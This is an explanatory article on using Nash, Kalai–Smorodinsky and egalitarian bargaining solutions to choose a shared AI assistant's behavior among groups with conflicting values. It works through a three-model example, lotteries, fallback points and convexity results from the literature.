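# Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions for agreement on AI values

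## The bargaining problem and AI behavior

In economics and game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. For example, a company and its union both benefit from avoiding a strike but disagree about wages. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome, given the outcomes the parties could reach together and what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. The theory goes back to 1950, when the mathematician John Nash published *The Bargaining Problem*, which derived a solution from a few general assumptions about the behavior of individuals and pairs of individuals. Economists have since proposed other solutions, of which the best known are the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, and the egalitarian solution.

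These rules matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because people with different values use the same system. A developer can let users adjust a language model's tone and much else, but some of its behavior has to be the same for everyone, such as whether it will answer a certain kind of question. In their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of controversial social questions, on which some users want directness and others want the model to avoid harm and stereotypes. They write that it is hard to define a single objective that is both tractable and socially legitimate when ethnic or political groups hold different values. Training still requires an objective, so whoever sets it chooses among the groups, even if unintentionally.

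### Two groups and three models

Suppose two groups, A and B, share one assistant and disagree about how it should handle questions on such a subject. The developer has trained three models. Each is a candidate policy, meaning one way the assistant could behave, and together they form the menu.

| Candidate policy | Behavior | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | answers freely | 10 | 0 |
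| Model Q | answers with context and warnings | 6 | 3 |
| Model R | declines to answer | 0 | 4 |

If the groups fail to agree, each gets its fallback. The pair of fallbacks, called the disagreement point, is (0, 0) in this example. A's figure always comes first.

The numbers are utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so they represent only preferences among lotteries over outcomes. If someone can rank any two lotteries and her rankings meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These conditions include that her rankings contain no cycles and that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries does not reverse their order. The example simplifies by treating each group as one such person. A's 6 for model Q means that A finds Q exactly as good as a lottery with a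 60 percent chance of P and a 40 percent chance of R. B's 3 means that B finds Q as good as a 75 percent chance of R and a 25 percent chance of P.

Those percentages describe what the groups want, but the utility scale is chosen for convenience, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. Replacing a utility *u* with *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged. B's utilities of 0, 3 and 4 could equally be written as 0, 7.5 and 10. The table therefore doesn't show that A would be happier with P than B would be with R. That claim requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one group's gain is larger or matters more than another's, which must be based on something other than the utilities.

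The groups may also agree on a mixture, a lottery over candidate policies, which each group values at the average of its utilities. A coin toss between P and R, for example, is worth (5, 2), though what a lottery means for a deployed assistant takes some working out. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some available policy or mixture produces. In the example, with the fallback included, it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives the standard form of the two-party problem as a compact convex set of utility pairs plus a point for the status quo. "Convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the set lies inside the set, which mixtures guarantee. "Compact" means, roughly, that the set is finite in extent and includes its edge, so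 that a best point exists.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no group can do better without another doing worse. The coin toss between P and R is not Pareto optimal, since model Q gives both groups more. The Pareto optimal outcomes lie along two edges of the figure, from R to Q and from Q to P. A group's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility from the fallback. Here the fallback is 0 for both groups, so each group's gain equals its utility. The ideal point lists the most each group could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback. In the example it is (10, 4), which no model or mixture achieves.

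The bargaining problem also applies to how developers train AI systems. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) derives the feasible set from the returns that different trained policies could achieve for the parties. The fallback is the return each party gets if cooperation fails. Garrido-Merchán writes that a designer has to specify this fallback but usually leaves it implicit.

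### Voting, adding up and bargaining

Most people would think of a vote before bargaining as a way to choose among P, Q and R. A vote needs only the order in which each group ranks the models. A ranks P first, Q second and R last, while B ranks them in reverse. If A has more members, P beats both other models by majority, whether B finds Q almost as good as R or almost as bad as P. The most common method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this method, when developers apply it to pooled judgments from many people, is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. With A in the majority, the Borda count also picks P.

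A majority can also approve something that leaves the minority worse off than if there had been no agreement. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the language model GPT-4.1 represent three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests, each in two versions. Under majority rule, the representatives adopted 15 of 24 final offers, and all 15 left some group with less than its fallback. When all three had to consent, they adopted only two, both of which helped everybody. Each menu contained exactly one plan that would help all three groups, so requiring consent protected the groups but usually failed to get them an agreement. Twelve games that one model played against itself are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, but they illustrate why a veto needs to come with a way of finding the plan that nobody would veto.

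The other familiar approach is to add up utilities. Its main support is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the AI system does too, and that all of them hold the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the AI system ranks them the same way. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

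*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*),

with weights that stay the same whatever the outcome *x*. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), on AI systems that act for several people at once, contains a more general result from which Harsanyi's form follows when those people share their beliefs.

The theorem does not supply the weights, and they can determine which option wins. If the figures in the table count equally, P wins with a total of 10, against 9 for Q and 4 for R. Doubling B's figures changes nothing about what B wants, but Q then wins with 12. Multiplying them by seven instead makes R win, with 28 against 27 for Q. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose fixing the scale by setting each person's worst option on the menu to 0 and the best to 1 before adding. In the example, this selects Q, with 1.35 against 1 for each of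 the others. The convention is sensible, but it is still a choice about how much each group's satisfaction counts.

The sum also does not depend on the fallback, so it can violate individual rationality, the requirement that nobody end up below the fallback. Baumann (2022) explains in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that economists do not usually count the sum as a bargaining solution for this reason. In the example, P leaves B exactly where it would be without an agreement. If B's fallback were worth 1 instead of 0, the sum would still select P, and B would be better off without an agreement.

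Bargaining theory begins with that possibility. It first identifies the outcomes every party could accept, given what each can fall back on, and only then chooses among them. This differs in kind from maximizing a weighted sum, however the weights are chosen. Peitler and Schlag point out that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution amounts to maximizing a single social preference that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The reason is easiest to see when a solution picks a lottery between two options, P and Q. Under such a preference, the lottery's value is an average of the values of P and Q, so it can't be better than both. If the lottery is among the best options, then P, Q and every other lottery between them must be equally good. A rule that selects only one of these lotteries is therefore doing something other than maximizing such a preference.

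### The case for agreement

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that alignment research has relied too heavily on adding up preferences, and they want to draw on bargaining and social contract theory instead. Part of their case concerns how to weight different people's preferences. Harsanyi's defense of equal weights assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which requires a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. They doubt that even one person's preferences always fit on a single scale. They also observe that the judgments developers collect are an unreliable guide to anyone's welfare. If most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model that learns from their pooled answers will almost certainly do harm.

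The political part of their argument is more distinctive. They argue that building an AI system that impartially served humanity's total satisfaction would run against the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of doing it, because developers need capital and are subject to the laws of particular countries. The attempt would also risk concentrating immense power, and the creators' own values would probably prevail. An agreement requires much less benevolence, since largely self-interested parties have reason to keep to terms that benefit each of them. It also requires less information, because the parties can negotiate broad standards, such as what an assistant must refuse to do, without first agreeing on how to rank all possible consequences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related practical point that people with conflicting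 preferences are more likely to collaborate on an AI system if its policy appeals to all of them.

This is a persuasive argument for taking the fallback seriously, but it does less to support any particular bargaining solution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what fairness requires. It may be enough that everyone gains from a fair starting position, as in the work of David Gauthier and Ken Binmore, or the terms may also have to be justifiable to each party as a reasonable person, as the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon argue in different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second view. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions fit more naturally with the first, because they take only utilities and a fallback as input and so cannot account for the reasons behind anybody's preferences.

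Their argument is also meant for a world of many AI systems with different rules. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, they see no great loss if each party runs its own. They are right. In the example, if A could use P while B used R, and neither minded what the other did, the groups would get (10, 4), which is the ideal point, and would have nothing left to bargain about. The bargaining problem arises where a behavior is common to all groups, or where one group's model affects the other group.

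Not everyone accepts the move away from voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that ad hoc ways of merging feedback may marginalize significant groups and sow conflict, and that the remedy is social choice theory, the study of voting and other rules for collective decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes this approach as adding up individual views fairly rather than looking for principles everyone accepts. It also raises the standard difficulty, made famous by Kenneth Arrow's work, that any rule that consistently ranks outcomes from individual rankings violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

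Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views does not free a designer from making deep moral commitments, and only moves those commitments elsewhere, often opaquely. Their argument is about aggregation, but it also applies to bargaining, where the designer makes these commitments by choosing the fallback and the properties the rule must satisfy.

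### Four rules, four outcomes

A rule is necessary because more than one deal can benefit everyone. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list the stakeholders in a situation and the possible actions, then simulate the conclusion that idealized bargainers would reach to maximize mutual benefit. In the example, that instruction would exclude P and R, because each leaves one group with nothing, but it would not settle the choice between Q and a mixture of Q with a little P or a little R. The three bargaining solutions each select a specific deal, but they don't all select the same one.

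| Rule | Principle | Outcome (A, B) | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | (6, 3) | model Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal shares of the best possible gain | (6.52, 2.61) | about 87% Q, 13% P |
| Egalitarian | equal gains | (3.43, 3.43) | about 57% Q, 43% R |
| Plain sum | largest total | (10, 0) | model P |

(In spite of the name, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use a different idea, the Nash equilibrium, and train a model towards responses that people prefer to those of any competing model.)

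Group A does best under the plain sum, then under Kalai–Smorodinsky, then Nash, then the egalitarian solution. Group B's order is the reverse. The groups could therefore end up arguing about rules instead of models, and they would need reasons that do not depend on which group benefits to settle the disagreement. Bargaining theorists look for such reasons in axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should have.

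- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible one would make some group better off and no group worse off.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the groups' places leaves the problem unchanged, the groups gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of one group's utility does not change the policy that the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in Nash's sense: removing options that the rule did not pick does not change its choice.
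- Individual monotonicity: if the feasible set grows while the other groups' best possible utilities stay the same, a group does not lose.
- Strong monotonicity, or resource monotonicity: if the feasible set grows in any way and the fallback stays the same, no group loses.

Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms, but it satisfies neither form of monotonicity. Kalai and Smorodinsky obtained individual monotonicity by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The egalitarian solution keeps that independence and, in problems like this one, also satisfies strong monotonicity, but it is not scale invariant.

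## From candidate models to a set of possible agreements

A bargaining solution takes a set of utility pairs, but a developer starts with trained models, so the first step is to work out how much each group values each model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which proposes serving users with a small portfolio of language models, uses a reward function that scores every response to every prompt. A model's value is its average score over the prompts people send and the responses the model gives. With one reward function per group, each model becomes a point with one coordinate per group, such as (6, 3) for model Q.

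The reward functions can be learned from people's judgments. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learned a separate reward function for each of several teachers with conflicting preferences, using each teacher's choices between pairs of short stretches of simulated robot behavior. They then trained a population of policies that weight the teachers' rewards differently, so that each stakeholder can select a favorite. When the stakeholders have to share one policy, they still need a way to agree on it.

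### Why mixtures matter

If the groups can only choose one of the three models outright, the bargaining solutions all give the same result. Each solution is the model with the highest figure in one column of this table.

| Model | Product of gains (Nash) | Smaller share of best possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Smaller gain (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 18 | 0.6 | 3 |
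| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three solutions pick Q. Mixtures change this by adding the outcomes between the points. If the groups adopt P with probability *t* and Q otherwise, A gets 6 + 4*t* and B gets 3 − 3*t*, so the outcome moves in a straight line from Q to P as *t* rises from 0 to 1. Mixtures of all three models fill a triangle, and the fallback adds the fourth corner of the feasible set.

At Q, A gets 60 percent of its best possible gain and B gets 75 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes these shares by adding a 13 percent chance of P, which gives both groups about 65 percent. The egalitarian solution equalizes the gains themselves. At Q, A gains 6 and B gains 3, so it adds a 43 percent chance of R. The Nash solution stays at Q because adding any chance of P or R lowers the product of the two gains.

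Allowing lotteries therefore affects how much each group gets. If the groups use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would prefer to ban lotteries, since its utility is 3 without them and 2.61 with them. If they use the egalitarian solution, A would prefer the ban, since lotteries reduce its utility from 6 to 3.43.

### What a mixture could mean for a deployed assistant

On the most literal reading, the developer draws a model at random once, at deployment, and everyone gets the model that comes up. The utilities in the example describe preferences among such lotteries, so averaging them is correct. But A's 3.43 under the egalitarian solution is then a 57 percent chance of 6 and a 43 percent chance of nothing. If R comes up, A is no better off than without an agreement and has good reason to demand a new draw when the developer trains the next model.

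The developer could instead hold a separate lottery for each conversation, with a 57 percent chance of Q and a 43 percent chance of R. Over millions of conversations, the actual shares would almost certainly be close to those percentages, so neither group risks losing everything. Each group then gets the weighted average of its utilities for Q and R if utility is an average over conversations, as in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not guarantee that it is. B finds Q as good as a 25 percent chance that everyone gets P and a 75 percent chance that everyone gets R, but it doesn't follow that B would accept P in a quarter of all conversations. If B fears that a single offensive answer will circulate widely, P in 13 percent of conversations may be almost as bad as P in all of them. Users can also keep starting new conversations until they get P.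 If 13 percent of conversations use P, someone who starts ten has about a 75 percent chance of getting it at least once.

A single model can also behave differently by topic, without any lottery. Suppose the subject divides into two topics and each group's utilities add up across them. A gets 10 from P, 8 from the first topic and 2 from the second. B gets 4 from R, 1 from the first topic and 3 from the second. A model that answers freely on the first topic and declines on the second then yields (8, 3), which is better for A than Q and just as good for B. No mixture of P, Q and R achieves this. Adding this model to the candidates enlarges the feasible set, so whoever chooses the candidates has a good deal of influence over the agreement.

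A developer can also interpolate the weights of two neural networks with the same architecture, averaging the numbers that training adjusts to make a third network. The third network has its own behavior, and its value to each group need not be the average of the other two networks' values. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines linear mode connectivity as the condition that, at every mixing ratio, the interpolated network's accuracy is at least the corresponding average of the two networks' accuracies. The paper lists only a few known cases, but one of them, fine-tuning with different rewards, is close to the case of P and R. Interpolation can also do better than a lottery, as *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports for interpolated motion-generation models that earned more than the average of the two experts' rewards.

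Interpolation can also fail, sometimes on one measure but not another. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes interpolation between a vision-language model and a version fine-tuned on human preferences. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models, but accuracy at visual understanding did not. If A cared about the first ability and B about the second, interpolation could be better than a lottery between the two models for A and worse for B. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging breaks down when two networks start from independent random weights or move far apart in fine-tuning. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers who train one model per preference and interpolate afterwards never train on the preferences in between, so they can't be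 sure that the compromise is good. It is safer to treat an interpolated network as another candidate policy and measure its value to each group.

### When one model can replace a lottery

The set of possible agreements is convex for any menu of candidate models if the developer is willing to choose among them by lottery. A developer who wants to pick one model without a lottery needs another reason to think that the set is convex or that lotteries would add nothing useful.

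One such reason comes from Markov decision processes, the standard model of repeated decisions in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the share of time *d*(*s*, *a*) that the system spends in each state *s* taking each action *a*. (When future rewards count for less, later steps get less weight.) If *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is group *i*'s reward, the group's expected return is

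*J*ᵢ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*),

with the sum running over all states and actions.

The shares in an occupancy measure can't be negative, they must sum to 1, and the share of time that the system spends in a state must equal the share of steps on which it arrives there. These constraints are linear, so the lists of numbers that satisfy them form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and any weighted average of two such lists satisfies them too. Every point in the polytope also belongs to some policy, which we can recover by dividing each *d*(*s*, *a*) by the total for its state. So for any lottery between two policies, some single policy gives every group the same expected return as the lottery. Alamdari and colleagues also use volumes inside the polytope to aggregate preferences, but convexity follows from the linear constraints alone. In the simplest case, with one state and three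 actions (answering as P, Q or R would), the polytope is a triangle with the three models at its corners.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that the corners of the set of achievable results all come from deterministic policies, which never randomize. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. With two objectives, a combination of at most two deterministic policies reaches any point on the Pareto frontier. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) contain similar convexity results for discounted rewards and for processes with a fixed number of steps.

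The policy that replaces a lottery is generally not a plain average of the two policies' action probabilities. Suppose two deterministic policies differ in only one state, where the system spends a share ν₁ of its time under the first policy and ν₂ under the second. To match a lottery that picks the first policy with probability *b*, Luo and Pappas show that the system must take the first policy's action in that state with probability

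α = *b*ν₁ / (*b*ν₁ + (1 − *b*)ν₂).

If the system returns to the state every two steps under the first policy and every five under the second, matching an even lottery requires α = 0.71. Each choice of the first action lasts less time, so the system has to make that choice more often.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) provides the other result, for a single predictor that serves several groups, such as a model that estimates income. It defines a group's utility as minus its risk, which is the group's average prediction error under some loss function. Suppose the true value is 0 for group A and 2 for group B, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 gives A a loss of 0 and B a loss of 4, and predicting 2 does the reverse. Predicting 1 is better for both groups than tossing a coin between 0 and 2, because it gives each a loss of 1 instead of an expected loss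 of 2.

Their theorem generalizes this example under either of two sets of assumptions. In the parametric version, the loss is convex and continuous in the model's parameters, and the set of allowed parameters is convex and compact. In the nonparametric version, the loss is convex and continuous in the prediction, and the set of allowed predictors is convex and compact. Both versions require a bound on the loss whose average is finite for every group. The set of achievable risks is then compact, though it need not be convex. Adding every lottery makes it convex without creating any new Pareto optimal point. A bargaining solution that picks a Pareto optimal outcome therefore picks one that a single predictor can achieve. Han and colleagues use this result to base a fairness criterion on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

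Neither result covers large neural networks. A network's loss is not in general a convex function of its weights, and averaging the outputs of two networks does not usually give the output of a third network of the same size. Han and colleagues leave models with very many parameters as an open problem because strict convexity may fail and the geometric properties weaken. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that a different convergence guarantee does not apply directly to neural policies, because it assumes a convex target and exact best responses.

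Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the whole Pareto frontier for a language model, but they assume that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses. Under that assumption, any lottery between two models is itself a model. They call the assumption easy to satisfy, although no network of fixed size can represent every distribution exactly. The frontiers in their experiments were convex, which is encouraging, but this is weak evidence where they trained on weighted sums of objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out that weighted sums cannot find Pareto optimal points where the frontier bends inwards.

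A fourth model, S, worth (3.2, 3.3), illustrates the problem. Without lotteries it is Pareto optimal, and the egalitarian solution would pick it over Q. But if we multiply B's utilities by *w* and add them to A's, S beats Q only when *w* is above 9.3 and beats R only when *w* is below 4.6, so no weighting selects S. A developer who trained models only on weighted sums would never find S and might conclude that the frontier had no dents. In some of their experiments, Zhong and colleagues also used an objective that can reach such points, so their evidence does not rest on weighted sums alone.

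### Whether a lottery can be better than its outcomes

If the set is not convex and lotteries are unavailable, the bargaining solutions need new definitions. Mariotti, Conley and Wilkie, and Xu and Yoshihara have worked on extending bargaining theory to finite and other non-convex sets. The axioms also need care. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, gives the example of a menu with only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). A rule that had to give both parties the same payoff would choose (0, 0), which is worse for both than either alternative. Peitler therefore lets a rule select several outcomes at once and requires only that the chosen set be symmetric whenever the problem is.

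Peitler objects to how the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can change when lotteries become available. He starts from the argument that a lottery cannot be better than both of its outcomes for anyone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. From this he derives an axiom, "no benefit of randomization", which requires that any outcome a rule selects without lotteries still be among those it selects with them. In the running example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions violate the axiom because they no longer select Q once lotteries are allowed. The Nash solution satisfies it there, but Peitler shows with another example that it can also violate the axiom.

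The set of all pairs of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one party gets no more than some number *x* is a square with its upper right corner missing. With *x* = 0.4, the rules pick the following outcomes, using Xu and Yoshihara's extensions of the first two.

| Rule | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) |
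| Relative utilitarian | (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) | the same two and every mixture of them |

In general, without lotteries, Nash picks (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1), while Kalai–Smorodinsky picks (*x*, *x*). With lotteries, both pick ((1 + *x*)/2, (1 + *x*)/2). The choice of (0.4, 0.4) is odd in its own right, since either party's share could rise to 1 without lowering the other's. A version of Kalai–Smorodinsky that used leximin, maximizing the smaller share and then the larger one, would avoid this by picking the same two points as Nash, but it would still violate the axiom.

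Peitler prefers the relative utilitarian rule, which maximizes

Σ (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) / (*b*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is party *i*'s utility from the agreement, *d*ᵢ its utility from the fallback and *b*ᵢ the most it could get. In the example this gives the same scores as Peitler and Schlag's scaled sum, so it selects Q whether or not lotteries are available.

His proof that the axioms lead to this rule is short for two parties. Scale invariance lets us set each party's fallback to 0 and its best outcome to 1. Consider a menu with (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). By Pareto optimality and symmetry, the rule must select both (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). Both must remain optimal once lotteries are available, and so must every lottery between them, because someone indifferent between two options is also indifferent between those options and any lottery over them. These points all have the same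 total, 1 + *x*, and any other problem with the same highest total fits inside this one. A weakened form of Nash's independence axiom then lets us remove the extra options without changing the choice among those that remain, as long as each party's best possible outcome stays the same.

A drawback of the relative utilitarian rule is that it may give one group everything. If the menu contained only P and R, each would score 1, as would every lottery between them. The rule would therefore rank leaving B with nothing and tossing a coin equally, while Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky would both require the coin toss, worth (5, 2). Defenders of the coin toss argue that giving both groups an equal chance is fair in itself, and that this fairness matters more than obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

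Peitler thinks the coin's appeal comes from things the theory sets aside. People may enjoy being treated equally in a public draw, but then the draw changes their utilities, and a secret draw would have no such benefit. A coin is also a sensible way to break a tie, which his rule permits. It also restrains a biased arbitrator, but he assumes an unbiased one. He cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. That comparison is weak, because a commercial arbitrator must usually decide who is right, whereas A and B may have equally good claims.

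Tie-breaking does not explain enough either. Suppose we replace P with a model worth (10, 0.04), so that B gets 1 percent of its best possible gain. The relative utilitarian rule now selects the new model outright, because it scores 1.01 and R scores 1. The Nash solution still picks an almost even lottery, worth about (5.05, 2). It is hard to believe that so small an improvement for B should take away its 50 percent chance of getting R. We also cannot assume that the arbitrator is unbiased when it is a developer with its own customers and opinions.

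Peitler's objection is strongest against a single draw at deployment, where one group ends up with the worse model and all it got in return was a chance at the better one. If the developer instead divides conversations between the models, and each group's utility averages over conversations, neither group is gambling. The division is a definite arrangement, so it belongs in the feasible set even when lotteries are banned, and choosing it does not violate the axiom.

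## The outcome if the groups do not agree

All three bargaining solutions measure gains from the fallback, which has been (0, 0) so far. Suppose instead that the developer would withdraw the assistant if the groups did not agree. A wants its questions answered, so it would still get 0. B mostly wants the assistant to stay off the subject, and withdrawal achieves most of that, so suppose B would get 2.5. All three solutions now pick a different outcome, even though the models and both groups' preferences are the same as before.

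| Rule | Outcome with fallback (0, 0) | Outcome with fallback (0, 2.5) | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (4.5, 3.25) | 75% Q, 25% R |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (3.83, 3.36) | about 64% Q, 36% R |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (1.29, 3.79) | about 21% Q, 79% R |

On the edge from R to Q, B gets 4 − *a*/6 when A gets *a*, so B's gain is 1.5 − *a*/6. The product of the gains, *a*(1.5 − *a*/6), is largest at *a* = 4.5, which gives the Nash outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves furthest because B's stronger fallback also reduces the most A can get, from 10 to 6.67 when B keeps 2.5. The Nash outcome is the least sensitive because Q is a corner of the feasible set. The Nash solution stays at Q until B's fallback rises above 2, while the other two solutions start to move as soon as it rises above 0.

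A developer may be using a fallback without having chosen one. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn each party's reward function from its comparisons between responses, then look for the policy with the largest product of expected rewards. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the researchers add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the values positive. They note that different constants may lead to different policies. Adding a constant *c* to a group's utility and leaving out the fallback is equivalent to setting the group's fallback at −*c*. In the original example, adding 30 or more to both groups' utilities gives P the largest product, and P leaves B with nothing. The constant also sets a hidden zero point for comparing the groups. A developer can remove the constant by having people compare the fallback's responses with the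 other models' responses, then subtracting the fallback's value, which cancels it.

### Candidates for the fallback

The fallback should also be tolerable in itself, because negotiations sometimes fail. In a further experiment by Ali, the language model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups, each with a veto. Two of the four plans on each menu would have helped everyone, but 83 of 120 offers would have lowered some group's score. That group's representative voted no every time, so everyone got the fallback.

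Developers could use at least six different fallbacks for a shared AI system.

| Fallback | Who benefits | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The model before preference training | groups that want few refusals | run it on the same prompts and collect judgments |
| The model now deployed | groups that it already serves well | the same, with users who know it |
| No deployment | groups that need AI least | surveys, or paying people to go without |
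| A separate system for each group | groups with money, chips and engineers | forecasts |
| Each group's worst feasible outcome | groups that no option on the menu would hurt much | easy once the menu is fixed |
| Each group's guaranteed minimum | groups that can protect themselves | a model of everything the others could do |

The model before preference training is a natural starting point. For prediction, Han and colleagues recommend a similar baseline, such as predicting the average income for everyone. A group's possible gain then has a clear meaning, namely everything a model could learn about that group from the data. But a language model that has only learned to continue text is less neutral than an average. It picks up views common in its training text and has not been trained to decline questions, so it is probably closer to what A wants than to what B wants. Also, few developers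 would release it as an assistant.

The deployed model is a more realistic fallback, since a developer who gets no agreement will probably leave it running. Han and colleagues nevertheless advise against any baseline that is already a compromise between the groups, partly because a group that is content with it has no reason to bargain. In the example, if P is already deployed, the fallback is (10, 0), and A will veto every change. Q and R would be just as hard to replace, since each is Pareto optimal. This fallback describes A's position correctly if A really can block changes, but it is a poor basis for deciding what the developer should do, because whichever group got its preferred model first would keep it until better models made a new deal possible.

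Withdrawing the assistant doesn't reward past winners, but it gives a strong bargaining position to anyone who can do without AI. If B valued having no assistant at more than 4, it would reject every possible agreement. The value of having no assistant is also hard to measure. A developer could pay users to give up the assistant for a month, but that would measure what a person loses when everyone else still has it, which may be quite different from what they would lose if nobody had it. And if a competitor would quickly offer a similar product, withdrawing the assistant wouldn't leave people without one.

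### Separate systems

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as a couple buying a household robot or two countries, who could own one AI system together or get one each. Separate systems would interfere with each other. The couple's robots could carry on their owners' disputes, and the countries could enter an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe.

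The parties in Critch's model may have different beliefs as well as different values. Each knows what the other believes, and both know which policy they are choosing for the machine. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy has to evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. It also has to change the parties' weights over time. Party *j* starts with weight *w*ⱼ, and after the machine has made some observations its weight is proportional to

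*w*ⱼ × (the probability that party *j* gave to those observations, given the machine's actions).

The party whose beliefs predicted the observations better therefore gets more weight for its *values*, as if the policy were a bet on those observations.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. A robot that maximized a weighted sum with fixed weights could not offer them this bet.

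But one of them will end up with no cake. If their fallback was half a cake each, each person preferred the bet only because it had a higher expected value according to their own beliefs. Once the robot sees the color, the loser would rather have the fallback, so this kind of agreement needs a way to hold the parties to it.

Differing beliefs can also prevent a deal. Suppose that separate assistants would give A and B (4, 2), but A expects 7 from its own assistant and B expects 3. Nothing in the feasible set gives both of them what they expect, so at least one of them will reject any proposal, even though Q would be better for both than (4, 2). Nobody can observe the true figures in advance, and, as Critch points out, a party has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do alone.

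Critch leaves the fallback as an open problem, because choosing weights does not guarantee that both parties do better than they would without an agreement. In the earlier case, B's fallback is 2.5. If the machine gives A's utility a weight of 3 and B's a weight of 4, P and Q both score 30, and so does every mixture of the two. The machine could therefore choose P, which B would never have accepted. The parties have to agree on a point on the edge as well as on the weights.

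### Worst cases and Kosoy's proposal

The last two fallbacks in the table don't require a forecast of what the groups would do. A group's worst feasible outcome is the option on the menu that gives it the lowest utility. A's is R and B's is P, so this fallback is (0, 0) in the example. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the menu. If someone added a model worth (0, −4), neither group would want it, but B's fallback would fall to −4 and the Nash outcome would move from (6, 3) to (7.67, 1.75).

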